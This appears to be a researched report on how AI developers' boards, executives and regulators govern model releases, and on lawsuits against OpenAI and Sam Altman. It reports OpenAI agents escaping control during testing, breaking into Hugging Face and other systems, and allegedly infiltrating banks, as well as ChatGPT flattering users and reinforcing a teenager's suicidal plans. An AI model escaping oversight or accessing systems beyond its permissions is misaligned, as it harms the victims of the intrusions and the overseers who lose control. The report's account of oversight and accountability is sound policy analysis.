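Model safety is probably as central to a frontier developer as clean factories were to Blue Bell. But courts are more willing to enforce the oversight duty when a company has broken the law than when it has taken a bad business risk. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored the danger of subprime mortgages. In 2022 another judge dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to reach its customers. Shareholders alleged that the full board hadn't discussed cybersecurity for 26 months. But the board had assigned the subject to committees, and the shareholders had not shown that the directors had acted in bad faith or that the company had broken the law.

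SB 53 makes it easier to bring a claim against an AI developer's board, because skipping a promised test can now be illegal. Petrin found in May 2026 that courts had given directors almost no specific guidance on AI. He expects lawsuits by injured outsiders to help define what directors owe their own companies.

In version C, if the board had no way to receive safety results, shareholders could compare it to Blue Bell's board. If the board had a safety committee that received all three teams' reports and failed to connect them, the directors were probably careless but not acting in bad faith. In version B, the chief executive could breach her own oversight duty by cancelling a study to keep its result from the board.

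### Who may sue

Directors owe the oversight duty to the company and its shareholders. A shareholder who wants to enforce it usually brings a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company. The shareholder must normally have owned shares when the failure happened. They must also first ask the board to sue, unless they can show that too few directors could consider the request impartially.

Members of the public harmed by a product can't bring this claim, because the directors did not owe them the duty. They can sue the company for negligence, and they can also sue an executive who personally took part in the wrong. If nobody is harmed, shareholders may have no claim either, since the company in version A would be $500 million better off.

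Victims might be able to sue directors indirectly if a catastrophe bankrupted the company. In *North American Catholic Educational Programming Foundation v. Gheewalla* (2007), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that creditors of an insolvent company can bring derivative suits. People who had won damages that the company couldn't pay would be creditors, so they could sue the directors on the company's behalf. The directors' insurance might provide some of the money.

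### What public benefit status changes

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance three things: shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

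This gives directors more freedom to put safety first. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that Anthropic warned investors its structure could lead to decisions that conflict even with its "long-term financial interests". Directors of an ordinary company can also pay for safety, but they usually have to argue that shareholders will eventually benefit.

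The status does much less to require caution. Under Delaware law, directors must consider the people affected, but that requirement does not by itself create a duty to them. Courts will uphold a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a choice that some person of sound judgment would approve. A board could therefore consider the risk to the public and release the model anyway.

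Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. They must own at least 2% of the company's shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed on a stock exchange and that amount is less. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, a 2% stake would be worth $10 billion. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore allowed many more investors to sue, though they would still have to win under a test that is lenient toward directors.

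OpenAI's charter goes further than the statute by requiring directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security questions. The foundation that controls the company is a charity, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware can supervise it. They could act where members of the public have no right to sue.

### Who decides at each developer

The developers' published policies and company documents give different people the power to approve a release:

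| Developer | Who normally decides | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or someone he designates | The board, or the foundation's safety committee |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, under the 2025 policy | The board |
| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body | Alphabet's senior management and board |
| Meta | Senior managers, through a central review | The chief executive and the board |
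| xAI | Its 2025 framework named no one | The chief executive and the board of SpaceX, its parent |

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Sam Altman or his delegate then makes the final decision. Altman can therefore release a model that the group wants to delay, although the board may reverse his decision.

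The OpenAI Foundation holds only 26% of the commercial company but can appoint and remove all its directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, doesn't sit on the commercial board, which gives him some distance from the company's financial concerns. Many of the foundation's other directors do. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker it would be hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

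Anthropic gives outsiders less power over any particular release. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, who approved training and release decisions together with the chief executive. Jared Kaplan, who held the post, could give the chief executive a second opinion, but he was an insider, having co-founded the company.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says Anthropic can't commit to the stricter recommendations alone, because less careful developers might then set the pace. The company may still pause whenever it thinks it appropriate, as Anthropic (2026) clarified in April.

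A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, appoints and removes four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, so it would have to persuade those directors to act or replace them. Either step could take too long to stop a release planned for the following week. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found nothing in the company's prospectus that explicitly required executives to defer to the board on releases.

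Anthropic's board and trust must both approve going ahead when the company justifies it partly by marginal risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what other developers' models already create. Since April 2026, the trust can also request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers.

Small details can weaken these powers. In October 2026, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, pointed out that one of the trust's four board seats was empty and that the chief executive could break ties. The trust's directors therefore had no majority then. The trust's governing agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check how shareholders might change or dissolve the trust. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the company's share offering to put more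 pressure on the arrangement.

Other developers say more about when they would stop than about who would make them stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 companies' policies. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Google's and Meta's did both, while xAI's covered only releases. Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if it couldn't reduce the danger.

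Google DeepMind's 2025 framework required an "appropriate" governance body to approve the safety case for a model with dangerous capabilities before its general release. Meta's framework referred to senior decision-makers, and xAI said in its own that it intended to assign "risk owners" to particular dangers. None of the three frameworks gave anyone outside the company the power to refuse approval.

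Boards at these companies may also find it hard to resist the people who control the votes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds a majority of its votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him. The Straits Times noted that Meta had spent years resisting shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety, before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle them.

### The attempt to remove Altman

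OpenAI's board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. A nonprofit controlled the company at the time, and its directors didn't need investors' approval to remove him. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

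OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman but couldn't make anyone work for his replacement. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, the board would have controlled a company with few people left to run it. Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of their shares.

An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, alleged in 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

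Altman's firing shows more about whether a board can remove a popular chief executive than about whether it can delay a model. A six-week delay wouldn't require employees to accept a new leader, and some might support it. But a chief executive who refused to accept the delay could turn the dispute into one about his job. The new foundation can legally remove every director, yet it would face the same problem if staff sided with Altman again.

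### The EU's rules on responsibility

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks companies to divide responsibility for systemic risk, which includes large-scale harm from the most capable models, into four jobs:

| Job | Who might do it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages the risk | A board committee |
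| Managing the risk itself | Executives in charge of research or products |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | A chief risk officer or head of safety |
| Checking that the process is adequate | Internal or outside auditors |

The executive who monitors the risk should not also run research or product development. This makes it less likely that someone will have to choose between reporting a danger and launching their own product on time. The code also asks companies to provide enough staff, money and computing power for each job, and to let employees challenge decisions without fear of retaliation.

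In version C, these rules would have given someone the job of comparing the three teams' findings. But the code doesn't give the head of safety a veto. It lets a company go ahead only if the company judges the risks acceptable, and the company can still leave that judgement to its chief executive. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed the safety chapter. Meta refused, though it still has to comply with the AI Act.

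### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with four layers of control. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that these controls are effective, and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Each company will also choose an independent board committee to "oversee and receive reports" from these groups and make sure the company fixes any problems, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

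The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also doesn't say that the auditor or the committee can stop a release.

Companies could interpret "independent" differently too. Anthropic's prospectus describes a board committee on safety and risk, but because the co-founders control most of the votes, the company qualifies for an exemption from some stock exchange rules on independent directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

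The quality of the audits will depend largely on what auditors are allowed to see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the methods for this don't yet exist. The paper recommends giving auditors access to governance records and staff interviews, which might let them discover the cancelled study in version B or notice that the teams in version C weren't talking to each other.

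The accord could also affect shareholder lawsuits, even though nobody can enforce it directly. A board that never set up the promised committee would look more like Blue Bell's. A committee that received an alarming audit and did nothing would give shareholders evidence that it had consciously ignored a warning.

### A named person for every decision

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that these arrangements leave a basic question unanswered. It calls on each developer to say publicly who inside the company can stop a model, who answers for approving it, and what outside reviewers can do if they disagree. It also asks what happens when AI helps build new models faster than anyone can check them.

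A satisfactory answer must include a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, and a number that others can verify, such as how many decisions changed after someone objected. The company must also show that it has used or tested its power to stop a release, or admit that it hasn't. Anthropic's and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that executives can stop their own work, but not that anyone could make an unwilling executive stop.

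Before each important decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the plan, who made the decision and whether the company could still reverse it. It would add the outcome later. The public would see a summary naming the decision-maker, while an independent supervisor would see the full record. The supervisor would keep objectors' names confidential so that junior staff could speak freely.

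In version A, the record would contain the 1% estimate and the chief executive's written reason for overriding it. In version B, the evidence would be obviously missing from the record. In version C, the chief executive's name would still be on the decision, although nobody had warned her. Rosenbacke and colleagues want any later review to judge how she made the decision, not just how it turned out, and to examine the organisation as well.

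They also propose an independent supervisor inside each developer who could stop certain training runs, releases and uses of autonomous agents. Developers would pay into a shared fund, so that no company directly paid the people supervising it. A company can publish its decision-makers' names on its own, but giving an outsider the power to stop it would require a contract. The authors think that power should take effect only after enough developers have signed, because if only one company were bound, it could fall behind its rivals.

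Each developer would also publish how long it took to build a model and how long independent reviewers took to check it. Suppose a company builds a new model every four weeks, and its only review team needs six weeks for each. Every model would then wait two weeks longer than the previous one for its review to begin. Checking would not always have to be faster than building, but developers would commit in advance to which problems they will resolve before taking the next step.

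The Hugging Face incident shows why the delay matters. OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, before the break-in, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to a UN scientific panel that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. A board would not be acting in bad faith if it failed to respond to a signal that the company's engineers hadn't understood, but a faster review might have given the board a warning it could act on.

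The paper acknowledges that people who fear personal blame may choose whichever decision is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who protects his success rate by refusing the sickest patients. It also concedes that no theory it draws on proves that the proposed measures would work. Three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in persuading companies to keep records of their decisions.

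A company could also name the wrong person in the record. OpenAI's rules already let the chief executive delegate the final decision, and a subordinate might sign for a release without any realistic power to refuse it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require the named person to be senior and would extend the record to earlier decisions, such as which tests to run. An investigator could then see whether that person had a real choice by the time the release reached them.

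## What have courts and prosecutors done about AI executives so far?

By late November 2026, there was no known case in which a court had convicted an AI executive, or held one personally liable, over a safety decision. Florida has come closest to testing the question. It is suing Sam Altman by name and has investigated whether OpenAI committed a crime. Several other states have also taken action against the company:

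| Date in 2026 | Proceeding | Target | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Florida criminal investigation | OpenAI | Open in late September, no charges reported |
| 1 June | Florida civil suit | OpenAI and Altman | In state court, with no reported ruling in October on a request for a temporary order |
| 12 June | Subpoena from 42 state attorneys general | OpenAI | No lawsuit from the group by late August |
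| 16 November | California civil suit | OpenAI and unnamed defendants | Newly filed |
| 18 November | Arizona criminal investigation | OpenAI and other AI companies | Open, no charges reported |

### Florida's criminal investigation

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT about weapons and about when and where the campus would be busiest. Uthmeier began investigating OpenAI in April 2026 and two weeks later expanded the inquiry into a criminal investigation, according to WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (2026).

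His office has suggested that OpenAI may have aided the shooting. Under Florida law, a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Mondaq reports that the state has subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and its policies on reporting possible crimes to the police. The subpoena covers March 2024 to April 2026. Those records could show what OpenAI told its staff to do about a dangerous user, but they may not show that anyone there knew about Ikner.

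That gap matters because Florida's standard jury instructions, like the federal rule on aiding, require that the helper consciously intended the crime to take place. Prosecutors might do better with manslaughter by culpable negligence, which doesn't require intent, but they would then have to prove that OpenAI's conduct caused the deaths.

OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". If he described the conversations accurately, a jury would struggle to infer that anyone at OpenAI wanted the shooting to happen.

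### Florida's civil case against Altman

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Altman. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* counted ten claims, which require different kinds of fault:

| Claim | Number | What the state must show about fault |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair or deceptive practices | 4 | No intent to deceive, but penalties require that the defendant knew or should have known the conduct was wrong |
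| Negligence and gross negligence | 2 | A lack of reasonable care and, for gross negligence, conscious disregard of a likely danger |
| Defective design and failure to warn | 2 | A defect or missing warning, under strict liability |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | 1 | The defendant knew that a statement was false |
| Public nuisance | 1 | Unreasonable interference with public health or safety |

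Florida could win some claims against OpenAI without proving what any executive knew, but to win against Altman, it needs to connect him personally with the wrongdoing.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release, and personally chose which features went into production. It accuses him of "reckless and willful conduct" and "utter disregard for the risk to human life". Most of the supporting facts could describe any chief executive who takes a close interest in the product.

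Florida makes a much more specific allegation about GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The state alleges that OpenAI compressed the model's safety evaluation into one week to launch before Google. When safety staff asked for more time, "Altman personally overruled them", according to the complaint as quoted in Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. If the state can prove this, it will have shown that a named executive rejected a warning, as in version A of the invented case.

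It is still an allegation. Florida claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It makes all its other allegations "upon information and belief", meaning it believes them but has no first-hand knowledge. OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, later admitted that the GPT-4o process was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". That is good evidence that the testing was rushed, but it doesn't establish who refused the extra time. OpenAI told the Washington Post in 2024 that it had not cut corners on safety.

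The state also relies on the New Yorker's investigation of Altman, in which a board member called him "unconstrained by truth". Remarks like this may damage his reputation, but they are weak evidence in court. Judges generally don't let jurors conclude that a person lied on one occasion because he is said to be a liar.

Altman may be dismissed from the case before a court considers any of this. He lives in California and has reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no jurisdiction over him, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Florida argues that he personally directed conduct that harmed people in the state. If Altman won on this point, Florida could still pursue the company, and other claimants could sue him in California.

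The two sides spent the summer arguing over which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court on 2 July, arguing that one claim relied on a federal children's privacy law. Florida replied that it was suing only under state law and had mentioned the federal rules to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported on 14 September that a federal judge had returned the case to state court. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

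### The request to stop new models

Two weeks later, on 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. The order would also bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from misrepresenting the product's safety. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reported that the request covers Altman as well as the company.

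Uthmeier based much of his argument on the industry's own warnings. He wrote that AI leaders who said they could not slow down alone had "asked the government to tie them to the mast", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). He also quoted Jacob Coxon's accusation that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". As further evidence, he cited the Hugging Face break-in, attempted hacks of US government sites and an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department system, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*.

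Altman's statements are probably more useful to Florida than Coxon's, because a court can generally use a party's own words against him. Coxon had worked for both companies but was leaving Anthropic when he made his accusation, so he wasn't speaking for OpenAI. Altman's statements still have limits, because he supported a slowdown across the industry, which is different from agreeing that one state should stop one company.

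OpenAI answered that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also said it would work with Florida on industry-wide rules. The pause weakens Florida's claim that it needs an urgent order, although OpenAI can end the pause whenever it decides the safeguards are good enough.

The requested order also goes well beyond the harms described in the original June lawsuit, which was mainly about ChatGPT's effects on users and how OpenAI advertised it. An order against new development would cover models that nobody in Florida had used. A judge would have to decide whether consumer protection law allows this and whether a Florida court should control research in California. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, published in October, mentioned the request but no ruling on it.

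### The university shooting lawsuits

Victims' families and survivors have brought their own cases over the Florida State University shooting. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of the two people killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. In October OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three suits. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that the company argued that it isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information from a chatbot and that ChatGPT is not a product.

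If ChatGPT is a product, the families can argue that its design was defective without having to show that OpenAI was careless. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It contrasted them with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools.

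ChatGPT resembles both. It answers questions like a reference book, but OpenAI also designs how it responds to a user who seems dangerous. The families have a stronger product claim if they challenge that design, such as the lack of a system for alerting staff, than if they challenge a particular answer.

OpenAI has also relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. One victim's widow replied that the amendment can't protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a man used it in a triple murder. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession, and the families would struggle to prove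 similar intent.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company and its two founders, blaming its companion chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a Florida federal judge let most of the claims proceed. The judge declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and allowed product liability claims based on the app's design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial on whether the founders were personally responsible.

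Survivors of the shooting and victims' families have since amended their claims. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the new versions too, arguing that established law does not recognise them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 25 November). If the judge agrees, the cases could end before OpenAI has to hand over the internal records that would show what its managers knew.

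### Family lawsuits that name Altman

The best-known private case against Altman is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and discouraged him from letting his family see how distressed he was.

The Raines connect Altman to the death through the GPT-4o launch. They allege that he brought it forward to beat Google by a day and overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing. Florida's complaint makes the allegation about safety staff in almost the same words. Florida may have repeated what the Raines alleged, so its complaint doesn't necessarily corroborate theirs.

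In October 2025, the family amended its complaint to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct as well as recklessness, alleging that the company had loosened its rules for conversations about suicide. Company leaders are easier to blame for a deliberate change to a safety rule than for a danger nobody noticed. But such a change would not prove that they wanted anyone to come to harm, or that Altman approved it.

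OpenAI denied that it caused Adam's death, saying that he had broken ChatGPT's terms of use and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A jury could count those messages as evidence of a working safeguard. It could also ask why the system let the conversations continue when it had detected so often that he was in danger.

Timing complicates the case against Altman. Adam died about 11 months after GPT-4o's release, so the Raines have to show that the tests OpenAI skipped before launch would have revealed the problem and that the company would have fixed it. But OpenAI also had those months to discover the problem while people were using the model. Evidence that Altman received a warning during that period and did nothing might be more damaging than evidence about the launch.

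Other families have also named Altman in lawsuits, seven filed in California in November 2025 and one filed that December over a Connecticut woman killed by her son. Her estate alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced the son's delusions and that Altman had personally overridden safety objections. In November 2026, OpenAI still faced several suits over delusions, suicides and violent crimes, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

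In May 2026 a jury found that Elon Musk had waited too long to sue OpenAI and Altman for allegedly abandoning the company's charitable mission, and the judge accepted that finding. Tom's Hardware reported that Florida relies on evidence from the trial, including the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and a former director's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying".

### What documents proved against Meta and its founder

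Two verdicts against Meta show how claimants can use a company's own records. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about children's safety on its platforms. According to Mondaq, jurors saw evidence that the company knew of specific harms, was repeatedly warned from inside and outside, and kept the design choices that made those harms possible.

The jury found 75,000 violations, and New Mexico's maximum penalty is $5,000 for each:

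75,000 × $5,000 = $375 million

In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million towards repairing the damage. Florida can seek up to $10,000 per wilful violation from OpenAI, so 75,000 violations, the same number as in Meta's case, could cost OpenAI $750 million. Per-violation penalties are much larger than a fine for a single bad decision, because a court can count each misleading statement or affected user separately.

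Meta had told Congress that children under 13 were not allowed on its platforms and that it removed their accounts. In its case against Meta, Florida quotes an internal document in which someone at the company wrote that it had "insufficient means to detect and remove u13s at scale", according to WUSF's *Florida taking next step against Instagram after rejecting nationwide settlement* (2026). If the quotation is accurate and in context, it helps prove that the public assurance was misleading and that people inside the company knew it. To use the document against Mark Zuckerberg, Florida would also have to show that he had seen it or already knew what it said.

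Also in March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. It awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive damages. Zuckerberg testified at the trial, but the verdict was against the companies.

California generally allows punitive damages against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in or approved malicious, oppressive or fraudulent conduct. Jurors could therefore award them against the company because of a senior person's misconduct without making that person pay.

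Judges have been reluctant to hold Zuckerberg responsible simply for the position he holds. New Mexico originally sued him too, but he was no longer a defendant by the trial. In a large group of federal lawsuits over social media and children, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice dismissed claims against him in 2024. The families first argued that he had a duty to reveal the dangers because he was Meta's trusted public face and knew far more than its users. She rejected that argument because it could create a similar duty for any well-known person.

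The families tried again with more detail about his control of the company. Gonzalez Rogers held that control was not enough without evidence that he had taken part in hiding the dangers. Her reasoning would weaken the parts of Florida's complaint that describe Altman's general authority. It would protect him less from the GPT-4o allegation, which concerns something he allegedly did himself.

### California's lawsuit over the agent intrusions

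On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other intrusions, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The lawsuit concerns what happened inside OpenAI's testing programme, whereas the cases against Altman mostly concern people who used ChatGPT.

Smalley reported that Bonta alleges OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He points out that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for almost a decade. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during experiments and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored obvious signs that agents had escaped.

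OpenAI could cite in its defense the UN scientific panel's conclusion that the company's engineers had seen unusual traffic but had not understood its wider significance. California can win without proving recklessness, but evidence that staff knowingly carried on could affect the size of the penalties.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, although it had publicly reported only 27 incidents, according to Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026). Not all of those episodes were cyberattacks, and some may have been harmless, but if the figures are right, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of them. Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

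OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out" one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. Anthropic and Meta disclosed intrusions of their own, which partly supports this defence, but a problem can be common and still result from carelessness.

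California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If 80 losses of control counted as one violation each, a defendant would owe $200,000. The state estimates that the agents took about 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack alone, and if each action were a violation, the penalty would be $44 million. OpenAI could afford either amount. It would have more to fear from the orders Bonta also wants, which would make it change how it tests models and give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

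Bonta named no executive in the suit. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, its commercial arm and 100 unidentified "Does", placeholders that let the state add people or companies later. Bonta blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This accusation is against the organisation, and California can pursue it without determining who approved the test. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

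### Other inquiries

Some investigations began before anyone knew about the break-in. In June, a coalition of attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for information about advertising, health data, minors and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of the subpoena. By November, at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026).

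After the break-in, 15 states jointly demanded an explanation from OpenAI. Their attorneys general contend that it ran an experimental model without adequate safeguards or oversight, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Senator Josh Hawley, the Federal Trade Commission and Australia's parliament have also made inquiries. These inquiries can uncover documents and testimony that a prosecutor or claimant might use later, but none of them can convict an executive.

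### Has anyone opened a computer-crime case?

On 18 November, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", according to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*. She declined to name the other companies or the banks. The reports don't describe what the agents did, mention any affected customers or identify the law that someone may have broken.

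Mayes said her office was examining whether violations were still happening. Continuing violations could help prosecutors prove that a person acted knowingly. If a company's managers learn that agents are inside a bank's systems and leave them running, it is much harder for those managers to claim that the next intrusion was an accident.

Prosecutors might also pursue AI companies for false reports to regulators, as they did with the self-driving car company Cruise. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to federal safety regulators. In November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors announced no charges against any executive,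 and the crime Cruise admitted was the false report, not its decision to put the car on the road.

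## Does the threat of personal punishment make companies safer?

Executives seem to take more care when a court or regulator can punish them personally, but there is little good evidence that this prevents serious accidents. British and Australian bankers report better management under personal liability. In South Korea, workplace deaths fell only modestly after a tough law on chief executives took effect, and they fell least in the businesses it covered first. There is even less evidence for rare catastrophes, which lead to few convictions for executives to learn from.

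### Why punish a person as well as the company?

The deterrence argument is that people take fewer risks when they expect to suffer the consequences themselves. When a company is fined, its shareholders bear the cost, while an executive who profited from rushing may keep the money. Dennis Muilenburg lost his job as Boeing's chief executive in 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes, but left with pay and pension benefits worth about $62 million. Boeing later agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, and Muilenburg paid $1 million to settle a regulator's claim that he had misled investors.

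A fine on the executive would have to be enormous to change her decision in version A of the invented case. Suppose she will earn a $20 million bonus for launching before the rival. If the chance of disaster is 1% and prosecutors would convict her half the time, her chance of punishment is 0.5%. The fine that cancels out the bonus is:

$20 million ÷ 0.5% = $4 billion

Few executives have that much money. Prison deters people who can't pay, and nobody else can serve their sentence. But the low probability of punishment still weakens the threat, because a 0.5% chance of ten years in prison works out to an average of only 18 days.

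Long prison sentences may not make up for a low risk of being caught. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found that this risk deters crime more than the length of the sentence does, though most of that research concerns ordinary crime. *What Works?* (2016), a review of corporate crime studies by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, found no clear effect from punishment alone and better results when agencies combined several measures, such as inspections and penalties.

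### South Korea's law on workplace deaths

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect in January 2022. It requires the person in overall charge of a business to set up a safety system, pay for it and check that it works. If a worker dies because that person neglected these duties, a court can sentence them to a year or more in prison or fine them up to 1 billion won (about $750,000). The law's stated purpose is to prevent serious accidents (Korea Legislation Research Institute, *Serious Accidents Punishment Act*, official translation, 2021), so the number of deaths is a fair measure of its success.

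The Act first covered workplaces with at least 50 staff and large building projects. In January 2024 it was the turn of smaller businesses, except those with fewer than five staff. The labour ministry counts deaths in accidents that it investigates for possible safety violations:

| Year | Larger workplaces | Smaller workplaces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 248 | 435 | 683 |
| 2022 | 256 | 388 | 644 |
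| 2023 | 244 | 354 | 598 |
| 2024 | 250 | 339 | 589 |

Total deaths fell by 14% over the three years. But from 2021 to 2023, deaths fell by less than 2% in the larger workplaces the Act covered, and by almost 19% in the smaller ones it didn't yet cover. If fear of prison had caused the drop, deaths should have fallen more in the larger workplaces.

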